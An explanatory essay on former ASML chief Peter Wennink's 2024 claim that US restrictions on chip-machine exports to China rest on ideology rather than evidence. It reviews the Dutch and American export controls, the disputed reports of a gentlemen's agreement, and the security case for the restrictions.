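# Peter Wennink's criticism of US restrictions on chip-machine exports to China

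## What did Peter Wennink say about US chip policy after he left ASML?

Peter Wennink ran ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the world's most advanced chips, for ten years until April 2024. On 6 July 2024 he told the Dutch radio station BNR that the chip dispute between the United States and China was based on ideology rather than facts, and that he expected it to last a long time, possibly decades. Sterling reported the interview for Reuters that day in *Former ASML CEO says China chip fight will continue*. Most later accounts in English trace back to that short report.

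Since 2018 the US government has pushed for tighter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, citing security. By the summer of 2024 the limits covered ASML's two most capable kinds of machine, and US officials wanted to extend them to the maintenance of machines already in Chinese factories.

### Wennink and ASML

Wennink worked at the accountancy firm Deloitte for more than two decades before he joined ASML as chief financial officer in 1999, according to Bloomberg. He became chief executive in 2013, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. He led the company with Martin van den Brink, who ran development while Wennink looked after the finances. In *Christophe Fouquet’s ASML must reinvent itself*, Raaijmakers describes Wennink as the company's diplomat and figurehead. It was therefore mostly his job to argue with governments when they began to take an interest in ASML.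 During his term, the company's market value rose from €27 billion to €333 billion.

ASML had set Wennink's retirement for 24 April 2024 (ASML, 2023), so the BNR interview took place about ten weeks after he left. He could speak more freely because he no longer had any role at the company, though he had said fairly similar things while he was in charge.

### What the machines do

Manufacturers build a chip up in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each critical layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other tools then etch that pattern into the material underneath. How fine the pattern can be depends mainly on the light. The narrowest closely packed lines that a machine can print in one exposure are roughly

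k₁ × λ / NA

wide, where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k₁ is a factor that chipmakers can push down with various tricks, but not below 0.25.

ASML's older type, the DUV machine, uses deep ultraviolet light. The best DUV models work at 193 nanometres and are called "immersion" machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. The EUV machine uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, with an NA of 0.33 in the standard model. With k₁ at its minimum, the formula gives a limit of about 36 nanometres for immersion DUV and about 10 for EUV. Neither quite reaches its limit in practice, but the ratio of three and a half to one is about right. The shorter wavelength makes the EUV machine much harder to build. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel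 through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and can cost more than $200 million, and only ASML makes them.

A chipmaker without EUV machines can get round the limit, up to a point, by multipatterning. This means splitting the pattern for one layer into several coarser ones and printing them in successive passes, each lined up with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra passes raise the cost because they take time and spoil more chips. IO+'s *A Sputnik moment, the Silicon Curtain, and ASML’s role* (2024) reports that Marc Hijink, a financial journalist who wrote a book on ASML, told a panel in Paris that China makes relatively advanced chips this way. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a smartphone to rival the iPhone, and Bloomberg reported that its makers had produced the chips with ASML's immersion machines and tools from two American suppliers.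 This explains why controls on EUV machines alone did not satisfy the US government for long.

The chips that train and run large AI models need as many transistors as possible for a given area and power budget, so they benefit from smaller transistors. The leading manufacturers, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, depend on EUV machines for their most advanced products. Hijink counted AI chips among those products, and the US has presented its pressure on ASML as a way to hold back China's military and its AI capabilities.

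### The restrictions up to mid-2024

The controls had built up over about six years by the time Wennink spoke to BNR:

- 2018: The Dutch government approved a licence to export EUV technology to China, according to van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The US government objected on security grounds.
- 2019: The Dutch government, under US pressure, began to keep EUV machines from China. The date comes from Wennink himself, in an interview with the newspaper NRC on which Sterling also reported.
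- January 2023: The Netherlands and Japan agreed with the US to widen the controls. Fortune (2023) observed at the end of that month that Wennink was about to help the US hobble Chinese chipmaking further, and might damage his own business in the process.
- January 2024: Dutch restrictions on exports of immersion DUV machines took effect. US officials had already asked ASML to halt some scheduled shipments before that date. The company expected the measures to affect up to 15% of its 2024 sales in China.
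- First half of 2024: The US pressed for an end to the servicing of machines that ASML had already sold to Chinese customers.

Bloomberg wrote that Beijing had "always been banned" from buying EUV equipment, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 licence. Most likely, the licence lapsed before ASML shipped anything under it. It is still unclear whether some EUV technology reached China anyway. In *Antwoorden van de minister van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking op vragen*, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), answered a member of parliament about a Bloomberg report that US officials feared it had.

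Claims about servicing also call for caution. The market research firm TrendForce wrote in *ASML Former CEO Predicts Chip War Between China and the US* (2024) that the US had announced limits on servicing in April 2024. Sterling, writing in July, said only that the US "has sought" to stop it, which is the safer wording. Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China analyst at the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, pointed out in IO+'s *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML’s boardroom* (2024) that ASML's machines do not function unless ASML maintains them. A ban on servicing would therefore gradually deprive Chinese factories of the machines they already have, which a ban on new sales would not do.

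### The BNR interview

Wennink mainly criticized how governments were debating the restrictions. He said "these kind of discussions" were taking place on the basis of ideology, not "on the basis of facts or content or numbers or data". Techzine's *Former ASML CEO Wennink*, a separate account of the interview, adds that in his view the Biden administration could well have reached very different conclusions from the figures. This is the closest he comes to a checkable claim in either account, but neither gives the figures.

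He said this bothered him as a manager because a company like ASML has to balance its stakeholders' interests. "If ideology cuts straight through that," he said, "I have problems with that." Techzine lists the stakeholders as customers, employees, suppliers, shareholders and society, and says Wennink saw balancing their interests as his most important function. It also reports that he had a grievance against the Dutch government, which had accepted the restrictions at America's request.

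Wennink included China among the interests to be balanced because ASML had had customers and staff there for 30 years, "so you also have obligations". In the published passages, he did not say whether he meant contracts, loyalty or something else. One possible obligation is servicing, which was under threat. Customers who have paid tens of millions of euros for a machine that stops without ASML's maintenance have some claim on the company. But this is an interpretation, and he does not make the connection in either account.

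Wennink said he had lobbied where he could to keep the export restrictions from becoming too tight, and had also complained to senior Chinese politicians when he felt that ASML's intellectual property was not being respected enough. He said people in Washington may sometimes have thought he was "a friend of China", but he denied this and said he was a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders.

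"Lobbied where possible" may be an understatement. Diederik Baazil, who wrote a book with Cagan Koc about ASML's place in the struggle between the great powers, discussed this period in *Klem tussen Amerika en China*, an episode of the Dutch podcast Betrouwbare Bronnen. According to the programme notes, Wennink tried to keep politicians out of the company's affairs as far as he could, protested forcefully at the Dutch prime minister's office and insulted his hosts at the White House. If that is right, the suspicion in Washington was based on more than ASML's sales figures.

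Finally, Wennink expected no early end to the dispute. Sterling paraphrases him as expecting it to last decades, and Techzine gives the same time span, so he very probably said something like that, although his quoted words are milder: "This is going to go on for a while". The only reason either account gives is geopolitics. He had explained a bit more of his thinking in a 2023 interview with Bloomberg, warning that pressure would make China redouble its efforts to develop its own machines, since "the laws of physics in China are the same as here". On that view, each side's moves give the other a reason to continue, and decades is not a strange estimate.

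### How far the record can be trusted

The reported remarks are only a few sentences long, and Wennink presumably spoke them in Dutch and Sterling translated them. The translation matters because the whole charge depends on the word "ideology". Later outlets also made the claim stronger. TrendForce, citing Reuters and the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reported Wennink as saying that the chip war lacks a factual basis and is entirely driven by ideology. Tom's Hardware, working from TrendForce, wrote in *US, China Chip War may continue for decades, says former ASML CEO* that he believed the war exists exclusively for ideological reasons. The quotation in Sterling's report contains neither "entirely" nor "exclusively", and it refers to the discussions, which are narrower than the conflict.

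Tom's Hardware also wrote that each government may have suspected Wennink of siding with the other, while Sterling mentions only Washington. It added that his position mainly served stockholders and executives, but his own list puts customers first and leaves out executives. Sterling is therefore the source to use for Wennink's words, with Techzine as a partial check on the gist.

This is the only farewell interview in which Wennink discussed chip policy, though press coverage sometimes gives the impression of a series. He also gave a parting interview to the Dutch magazine Management Scope, but the lines Bloomberg quoted from it concern ASML's Dutch character and the Netherlands, which he called "fat, dumb and happy". Eindhoven News' *Former ASML executive Wennink expresses concerns* reports that he explained the phrase on a local talk show after he had left. In March 2024, while still in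 office, he had complained that politicians took too little interest, amid worries about the Dutch business climate.

Wennink's BNR remarks fit a position that he held for years. Van Gerven's *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question* summarises the earlier NRC interview, in which he questioned whether the controls were fair. In November 2026 he said on a podcast that Europe should have used far more of its political weight to protect ASML from American interference, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026). By then ASML faced the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment.

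### The argument and what it leaves out

Laid out in steps, the case that Wennink made on BNR looks something like this:

1. The head of ASML has to balance the interests of customers, employees, suppliers, shareholders and society.
2. After 30 years in China, ASML has obligations to customers and staff there.
3. The restrictions prevent the company from striking that balance.
4. A government may interfere in this way only if the facts support it.
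5. The case for the restrictions rests on ideology instead.
6. So the restrictions are objectionable.

He said the first two more or less outright, and the third is what he meant by ideology cutting "straight through". The fifth is the charge itself. The fourth appears in neither account, but the charge depends on some version of it. If governments could override a company's obligations for any reason, it would hardly matter whether the reason was ideological.

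The fifth step is the weak point, because Wennink does not say which facts the US government ignored or what he means by ideology. He could have meant that American officials made up their minds before looking at the evidence, a serious criticism that documents could in principle confirm or refute. He could also have meant that they were acting on a value, such as the belief that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in military technology. But nearly every foreign policy rests on some value, and acting on a value is compatible with using good evidence. Or he may have used the word loosely for great-power rivalry. His forecast suggests this, since he expected the dispute to last because geopolitical *interests* were at stake, and Techzine's account does not clearly separate ideology from geopolitics. But an interest in keeping a rival's army from getting better chips is not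 obviously ideological, and facts and numbers are directly relevant to it.

It is also unclear from the quotation whose ideology he meant. Sterling's paraphrase applies the word to disputes between the US and China, which would include both governments. Techzine applies it to the American restrictions, a reading that fits better with the rest of what he said.

Even if Wennink was right about the discussions, that shows less than the headlines suggested, because people can argue badly for a sound policy. To show that the restrictions were mistaken, he would have needed to address the security case for them, and in the reported passages he doesn't. He talks about a company's duties, but the decision belonged to governments, which have to weigh interests that chief executives aren't responsible for.

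In the quoted version of Wennink's stakeholder list, his friends are customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders. Only Techzine's version includes society, yet the disagreement is about society's interests. Gerrit van der Wees, a former Dutch diplomat who teaches at two American universities, argued in June 2024 that ASML harms world peace for as long as it supplies China, because its machines help China build advanced warships and aircraft faster. Van der Putten thought that cutting China off altogether went much too far. He said the machines ASML was then selling there mostly made ordinary chips, only some of which had military uses. But he accepted that the Netherlands, as an American ally, has an implicit obligation not to help arm a country that might one day fight the US. Both men were arguing about what society needs, and evidence could support or undermine their reasons. Anyone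 who wants to balance society's interests against those of Chinese customers therefore has to decide who is right.

A more cynical reading is that Wennink was defending revenue, since China accounted for a record 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. But he had told investors that there was enough demand elsewhere, and TrendForce reports that he expected the new restrictions to have no significant effect on the company's results between 2025 and 2030. A chief executive has good reason to reassure shareholders, so these statements deserve somewhat less weight. Still, they fit with his comments on BNR, where he put more emphasis on having to break faith with customers, for reasons he did not accept, than on the money.

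## What did he blame the Dutch government for, and how was he answered?

Techzine paraphrases Wennink as saying that the Dutch government's acceptance of the American demands thwarted his work and hurt above all the business interests that ASML had hired him to promote. Neither Techzine nor Sterling quotes him on this, so his complaint is less clear than his charge against the Americans. He was referring to the last cabinet of Mark Rutte, who left office four days before the interview.

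### From the Dutch government to Europe

Wennink returned to the subject in November 2026 on the podcast De Atlantische Blik. This time the Dutch news agency ANP quoted him directly, in a report that Nieuws.nl published. He said that the US had grasped ASML's strategic importance before the Netherlands and the rest of Europe did. According to him, the company began to climb the American agenda during Donald Trump's first term, reached the top under Joe Biden and has stayed there. Europe, he said, could have replied, "ASML is ours, hands off." He added that Europe didn't have to use the company against anyone, and that the two sides need each other's technology.

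Over two years, his criticism spread from the American government to the Dutch government and then to Europe as a whole. In 2024 he objected that politics had interfered in the running of a company, but in 2026 he wanted more political involvement, as long as it was European. These positions are compatible if he only ever wanted politicians to provide protection from other politicians. But his complaint that they failed to step in is awkward because he had spent years trying to keep them out of ASML's affairs.

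He also does not oppose trade barriers in general. In October 2026 he called for EU import quotas or tariffs if China does not limit its export surpluses and cheap Chinese goods push European companies out of the market, according to Monterie (2026), in *Ex-ASML-topman pleit voor importheffingen China*. This is hard to reconcile with the old suspicion that he was a friend of China, and suggests that by then he cared more about European industry than about free trade.

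The best evidence on whether Europe was slower than the US comes from Baazil and Koc (2025), *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), a book that relies heavily on unnamed sources. They write that the Americans raised ASML with Rutte at the White House on 18 July 2019, while Dutch journalists were guessing that the visit concerned oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The Dutch public was certainly behind, but Rutte was not surprised, because US officials had already made the same request several times that year at a lower level.

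Baazil and Koc also report that the Americans threatened to cut off the lasers that Cymer makes in San Diego if the Netherlands made the "wrong choice", which would stop production of EUV machines. This threat is a problem for the claim that "ASML is ours". Wennink listed German, Belgian, Swedish, French and English technology in the company's machines but left out the American part. ASML owns Cymer, but ownership doesn't help much if the US government can stop the lasers at the border. To say "hands off", Europe would have needed an answer to that threat, and the published quotations don't contain one.

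### What Rutte's cabinet decided in 2023

The Dutch government did not publish the terms of its January 2023 agreement with the US and Japan. On 8 March, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave the government's public justification in a letter to the lower house of parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She said the cabinet had concluded that national and international security required wider controls on chipmaking equipment. They would cover the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment, which lays thin films of material on the wafer. She described the selection as "surgical", meaning that the cabinet had tried to avoid needless disruption to supply chains.

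Officials would judge each licence application against three aims:

- keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military ones or weapons of mass destruction
- avoiding undesirable strategic dependencies in the long run
- preserving Dutch technological leadership

The last of these is partly in ASML's interest, since Dutch leadership in lithography is more or less ASML's leadership. So the cabinet did give the company some weight, though as a national asset rather than as a business with obligations to its customers.

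Schreinemacher would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of sensitive goods. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so she chose a national control list, which EU law permits on grounds of public security. The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) required exporters to hold a licence from 1 September 2023. It also allowed the government to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. In late 2023 the government used this power to partly revoke a licence for two DUV models bound for China, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

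Schreinemacher's letter named neither China nor the United States. When Eppink, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, asked why it didn't mention China, she replied that Dutch export policy is country-neutral and that officials assess every application separately (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*). The rules were worded neutrally, but the country of destination is one of the factors officials consider, so the policy could still affect China almost exclusively. The Chinese government evidently read it that way. After China issued a warning, Schreinemacher (2023) told parliament that Dutch trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and that she would keep explaining the Dutch reasons to China.

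Her only reference to the American role was that the Netherlands had held talks with "international partners". DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) was blunter, presenting the decision as an apparent response to US pressure.

The chronology gives some support to the view that the cabinet acted on its own judgement rather than simply giving in to the US. In an earlier letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), Schreinemacher explained that ministers had adopted the framework with the three aims on 18 December 2020. That was almost two years before the US imposed its own sweeping chip controls in October 2022, so the cabinet did not invent its reasons afterwards to suit those controls. But the Americans had been pressing Rutte since 2019, and the framework may itself have been a product of that pressure. Very likely the Dutch government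 found the security argument fairly persuasive but would have moved more slowly without US pressure. Outsiders can't tell how much conviction and pressure each contributed, because Schreinemacher declined to disclose other countries' positions and gave members of parliament the rest in confidence.

### How much say ASML had

Schreinemacher wrote in March 2023 that the government naturally worked closely with business in setting up the controls, because companies need to know where they stand and need time to adapt. She was describing consultation about how to introduce the controls, so it remains unclear whether ASML had any influence on the decision to have them. The company did have the chance to make its case. In January 2023, Fortune reported ASML as saying that it kept informing the authorities about the effects of proposed rules.

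A member of parliament asked Schreinemacher when she would disclose the concrete agreements with ASML about future exports to China. According to the Tweede Kamer's published answers, she pointed to the 8 March letter and to a closed briefing her officials had held the same day. The letter describes no agreement with ASML, so the public learned nothing about any agreements from her answer.

If Wennink felt thwarted at the time, ASML didn't show it publicly. Techzine wrote in March 2023 that the company expected no major impact from the measure. He may have been more worried about the precedent than about that year's sales. Still, ministers would have found it hard to treat the measure as seriously harmful to ASML when the company was telling investors otherwise.

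### The alleged gentlemen's agreement

The licence requirement took effect several months after the January agreement, and ASML could still ship some immersion DUV machines under licence until the end of the year. The most damaging question about Wennink's conduct is what the company did during this time, and the answers come almost entirely from unnamed people.

In January 2024, while Wennink still ran ASML, The Japan Times (2024) reported, in the first public account of the deal, that the US and the Netherlands had secretly agreed in 2023 to limit chip-machine deliveries to China until the formal restrictions began. The deal was supposed to give priority to customers elsewhere, but it "stumbled", in the newspaper's word, because demand from those customers was weak and ASML turned to China to make up for it. The Dutch government permitted more shipments, and Chinese chipmakers stocked up.

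The book by Baazil and Koc, published in November 2025, puts more of the blame on Wennink. The fullest English summary, 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, is third-hand because it relies on a report in NL Times. In this version, a gentlemen's agreement allowed ASML to deliver only the limited number of DUV machines it had already contracted to supply, but Wennink allegedly sold more. Rutte then reportedly told him that ASML was entering dangerous territory, that the Dutch government felt misled and humiliated, and that the company had better regain American trust.

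The second allegation in the book is that Wennink proposed that ASML continue the servicing the US wanted to stop, and that its engineers report on what they saw in Chinese factories. The phrase that made the headlines, that ASML could be Washington's "eyes and ears in China", comes from an unnamed senior American official quoted in the book, so Wennink may never have used those words himself.

ASML rejected both stories in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), dated 20 November. The company called any reference to such an offer factually incorrect and significantly misleading, and said the same of any claim that it "would or did consciously and willingly" break an agreement with a government. It had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate.

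ASML flatly denied the offer. Its denial about the agreement is narrower, because it would still be true if ASML had exceeded an informal limit through a misunderstanding or with Dutch permission. It also leaves open whether an agreement existed at all. The company added that it obeys all applicable laws, but nobody has accused it of breaking a law by ignoring a private understanding.

Baazil and Koc say that they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, and that the important revelations in their book always rest on several sources from more than one side. These are decent precautions, but readers can't check them. ASML did not cooperate with the book, and officials whose deal had failed had an obvious motive to blame the company. The Japan Times report adds less confirmation than it seems to, because Baazil and Koc covered the same negotiations for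 Bloomberg News and the two accounts may share sources.

The accounts also describe different promises. A promise to serve other customers first is much looser than a cap on deliveries to China, because when demand elsewhere is weak, a company can keep that promise and still sell China many machines. And if the Dutch government permitted the extra shipments, it is odd to treat them as a breach by Wennink alone. Most plausibly, some understanding existed, the parties interpreted it differently, and ASML chose the interpretation that suited it. This is a guess, though, and there is less public evidence for the alleged offer to report on customers than for the surge in sales.

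Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, thinks the whole affair is a distraction. Van der Lugt (2025), in *ASML deserved better*, mainly attacks a Dutch television report about spare parts for Chinese customers, but she also dismisses the story of the broken agreement as thinly sourced. She argues that export policy is a job for governments, and that politicians escape their own responsibility when they shift it to a company. This seems right as far as formal rules go, but if Wennink did give his word, he was answerable for keeping it. Her principle also limits what Wennink can complain about, since he can say that ministers decided badly, but hardly that they overrode his firm's interests.

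Whether the allegations are true matters for Wennink's complaint about the Dutch government. A prime minister who has vouched for a company in Washington, and then has to explain its sales figures, will find it hard to defend the company again. An offer to inform on Chinese customers would also be very hard to reconcile with the "obligations" to them that Wennink invoked on BNR, even if he made the offer so that ASML could keep servicing their machines.

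### Reactions

No minister, member of parliament or American official appears to have publicly answered the BNR interview, and there is no sign that Dutch columnists discussed it. The Dutch ministers Wennink was criticising had just left office, which may partly explain the lack of response. The available responses address the position he represented, and some predate the interview.

The closest thing to a reply from the Dutch government came two months later, when the next cabinet widened the controls. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, denied that the Americans had prompted the decision, saying "We decide that ourselves." This does not rule out American pressure, since a government can make its own decision under pressure. She said the decision concerned national security and had no economic motive. The economic affairs minister, Dirk Beljaarts, who belonged to the same party, was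 visibly less happy. NL Times' *Disagreements among PVV ministers over ASML export restrictions* (2024) reports that he wanted to keep both economic and security interests in view and remarked, "It may not be my way." After speaking to him, Klever said that they supported the same line.

*ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that the prime minister, Dick Schoof, had meanwhile said he would weigh ASML's interests. The article is mainly about Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, who also doubted the security justification for the curbs but suspected commercial motives, where Wennink had seen ideology.

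Several commentators had made Wennink's complaint before he did. In November 2023 the analyst Joris Teer told IO+ that the Dutch had agreed to the DUV restrictions relatively quickly, and that when the Americans really want something "they will enforce it". Teer was describing American power, and his point partly excuses Rutte. The columnist Menno Tamminga (2024) was harsher, writing in *Het vestigingsklimaat is bijzaak. Het politieke klimaat zit ASML dwars* that Rutte did nothing when America blocked the exports. By May 2024 Van der Lugt had argued that American coercion of ASML was a European problem rather than a national one, which is roughly the position Wennink took two and a half years later.

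Tamminga wrote during a dispute over foreign workers, international students and room to grow, which was separate from the one over exports. In January 2024 Wennink warned that ASML would have to expand abroad if the Netherlands sharply restricted immigration, and in March five members of parliament pulled out of a panel at an ASML conference, according to headlines on NL Times' *Peter Wennink* page. The government responded with "Beethoven", a large investment plan for the chip sector. Tamminga thought Wennink's real grievance was export policy, but his public threats concerned the business climate and are poor evidence of his views on China. Wennink kept his standing in The Hague, and a minister later commissioned him to report on the Dutch economy. Cursor's *Wennink advocates for internationalization and innovation* describes the report, which appeared in December 2025.

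By the time of the podcast, Dutch politicians sounded much more like Wennink, mostly because of a US bill, the MATCH Act. On the day ANP reported his remarks, Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned against the bill and said that "we are not a vassal state of the Americans", according to WNL's *Europarlemtariër Groothuis waarschuwt voor Amerikaanse chipwet* (2026). He was talking about the bill, not about Wennink. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government had already called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Yet in June the government had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, in the same week that it was lobbying against the bill, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

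The commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn thinks protests are not enough. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, Boekestijn (2026) proposes halting the supply of ASML machines to the US if Europe cannot get access to advanced American AI models, and starting talks with China if that fails. This would at least give "hands off" some force. But it would also mean using ASML against someone, which Wennink had said was unnecessary, and it would invite the US to cut off Cymer's lasers in return.

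## Were the restrictions based on ideology or on evidence?

The case for the restrictions contains several claims of different kinds, and Wennink's charge of ideology fits some of them better than others. Broken up, the case goes roughly like this:

1. With ASML's best machines, China could make much better chips than it can without them.
2. Better chips would add to China's military power and to its strength in AI.
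3. Keeping the machines from China is worth what it costs.
4. Keeping them from China will work, meaning that China won't soon get equally good chips some other way.

Three of these claims are factual, although the last is a forecast. Only the claim about worth is a value judgement, and even that depends on facts about costs. Wennink's charge that the restrictions were ideological would be serious if the US government had little evidence for its factual claims, or if no figures on costs could have changed its position.

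### What the machines add

The earliest detailed American argument is in a secret file that US officials gave Rutte at the White House on 18 July 2019. Baazil and Koc write that they know its analysis. By their account, American officials argued that Chinese chips lagged several generations behind, that China could "leapfrog" the gap with an EUV machine, and that the resulting chips would greatly damage America's military lead. The officials stressed that this was a security problem, not an economic one.

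A separate Reuters report from January 2020, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, supports part of this account. It quoted a former US official as saying that Rutte had received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology. Two accounts, almost six years apart, therefore support the existence of the file, but only Baazil and Koc describe the argument about chip generations.

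Wennink could hardly dispute that EUV machines make better chips, since that is why ASML's customers buy them. But "in one go" is probably an exaggeration, because the sale that worried the Americans was for a single $150 million machine, and a factory also needs many other tools and people who know how to use them. Even one machine, however, would have let Chinese engineers start learning.

The claim is weaker for DUV machines, because their value depends more on the other equipment in the factory. Van der Lugt points out that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, also relied on highly advanced American etching technology to make the chip in Huawei's 2023 phone.

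Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge even simple factual disputes, such as whether a 180-ton EUV machine is in China. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

### What better chips are good for

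The fullest public statement of the American reasons is in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rules issued that October by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The Bureau argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also mentioned AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. Because China deliberately removes the barriers between its civilian and military industries, a policy known as military-civil fusion, a supplier often can't tell where its products will end up. The Bureau therefore wanted to restrict the equipment itself as well as sales to known military buyers.

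The Bureau's statement of reasons contains some evidence. It cites 28 Chinese organisations already on the Bureau's blacklist, four of them because of supercomputers that US officials believed were used in nuclear explosive work. It also quotes a 2021 US intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. That explains the alarm, but countries built large nuclear arsenals long before advanced chips existed. The statement contains no estimate of how much weaker the Chinese armed forces would be without these chips, which is the figure that matters most.

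Weapons can often use simple chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech given on 16 September, President Biden's national security adviser said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He meant this as proof that export controls were hurting Russia, but it also shows that those weapons don't need chips made with EUV machines. The American case is stronger for heavy computing, such as simulating a nuclear explosion or training a large AI model.

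The Dutch government made the same claim with less support. In *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (Zeedijk and Van Leeuwen, 2024), the trade minister, Van Leeuwen, told parliament that advanced chips could contribute crucially to weapons systems. He cited Dutch military intelligence, but only for the point that China was seeking foreign knowledge, including Dutch knowledge of lithography, which doesn't show what the chips do in weapons. Zeedijk, a member of parliament, had also asked what Europe would gain by stopping China from making its own advanced chips when they were on sale worldwide. Van Leeuwen replied that uncontrolled exports of the machines could carry risks to national security. That barely answered the question, and if Wennink had exchanges like this in mind, his criticism had some merit.

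### ASML's customers with defence ties

In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied five Chinese customers with links to the defence industry in 2024. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* summarises the findings:

- The 24th research institute of CETC, a state-owned defence group, received a component for a chip machine. The institute's own brochures describe it as home to China's only national laboratory for military chips.
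- The Shenzhen International Quantum Academy received a DUV machine on 5 February 2024, when Wennink still ran ASML. The academy works on quantum sensing, a way of making very precise measurements that navies might use to detect submarines.
- The chipmaker GTA Semiconductor belongs to a group that the Chinese government itself calls military-industrial.
- Two more chipmakers, Si En and SMBC, are on US sanctions lists, and the US government links them to supplies for the Chinese armed forces.

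Nieuwsuur could not establish which type of DUV machine the academy had bought, whether ASML had needed permission to deliver it, or which products used the customers' chips. In written replies that NOS (2025) published, ASML described the items on Nieuwsuur's list as older, generic parts that needed no licence. It added that suppliers cannot judge for themselves which Chinese chipmakers should fall under export controls, because national security is a matter for governments.

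The Dutch foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025) that supplying China's defence industry was undesirable, but that companies may in principle export uncontrolled goods. The ministry leaves some machine parts uncontrolled because buyers can easily get them elsewhere. Exporters don't have to report a suspected military use unless it involves weapons of mass destruction. The EU's 1989 arms embargo on China doesn't trigger the reporting duty because it is only a political declaration.

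Van der Lugt objected in the trade magazine Bits&Chips that Nieuwsuur had not distinguished between old and leading-edge technology, or explained which parts ASML had delivered or for which systems. This criticism is fair, because a spare part for an old machine does not enable a military laboratory to make AI chips. She also says that quantum sensors depend on old chip technology. If so, the academy's purchase is irrelevant to the case for withholding EUV machines.

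But her objection does not refute the narrower finding, because ASML did not deny that its products had reached a military chip laboratory. This gives the American argument about military-civil fusion a concrete Dutch example. ASML's reply also weakens Wennink's charge, although the company gave it after he had left. If a supplier can't judge the security risk of its own customers, it is poorly placed to say that governments have judged that risk without facts.

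### What the restrictions cost

Until 2022, by Sullivan's account, the US tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. In his September speech he dropped that approach, saying that because advanced chips underlie so much else, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under the old goal, officials could measure the gap and stop tightening the controls once it was wide enough. The new goal sets no such limit, so no evidence of how far China lagged could show that the controls were already tight enough. Someone who thinks the US and China may one day fight over Taiwan could reasonably want the largest lead available, but this goal is still closer to ideology than anything else in the American texts.

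Wennink once estimated the costs at an online forum of the Hannover Messe, a German trade fair, probably in April 2021. According to Computable, he said that China imported 60% of the chips it needed, and that halting those imports would reduce sales by $80 to $100 billion and eliminate at least 25,000 American jobs. He added that 20 to 30 cents of every euro in sales goes to research and development. By his figures, research spending would fall by about $16 to $30 billion.

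These numbers are for a complete halt to China's chip imports, which is far more drastic than withholding lithography machines, so they are weak evidence about the restrictions on ASML. They also imply more than $3 million in lost sales for every lost job, which is a lot even for chip companies. Perhaps 25,000 jobs was a cautious minimum, or perhaps companies outside the US would have lost much of the revenue.

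The argument about research is more interesting because it connects costs to security. If American chip companies lose Chinese customers and cut their research as a result, the American lead shrinks, which works against Sullivan's goal of keeping the largest possible lead. Data could help settle whether this happens.

Wennink also cited facts about fairness. In the December 2022 NRC interview, he said that American companies could sell China chips made on EUV machines, while ASML could not sell China the machines. Van Gerven reports that he also said American toolmakers had profited from the EUV ban. Without EUV machines, SMIC had to rely on multipatterning, which takes a great deal of etching and deposition equipment, mostly from the US. According to Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Pushes Back on Chip Gear Export Restrictions to China* (2022), Wennink said that China accounted for more than 25%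 of the American toolmakers' revenue but only 15% of ASML's sales.

Wennink was right about the previous three years, but his complaint was already partly out of date. Two months earlier, the Bureau had restricted exports to China of the most powerful computing chips and some American chipmaking equipment. American companies could still sell China less powerful chips made on EUV machines, so some of the double standard remained.

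There is also a decent reason to treat chips and machines differently. A government can stop chip sales at any time, but a machine that has already been sold keeps making chips for years, as long as someone maintains it.

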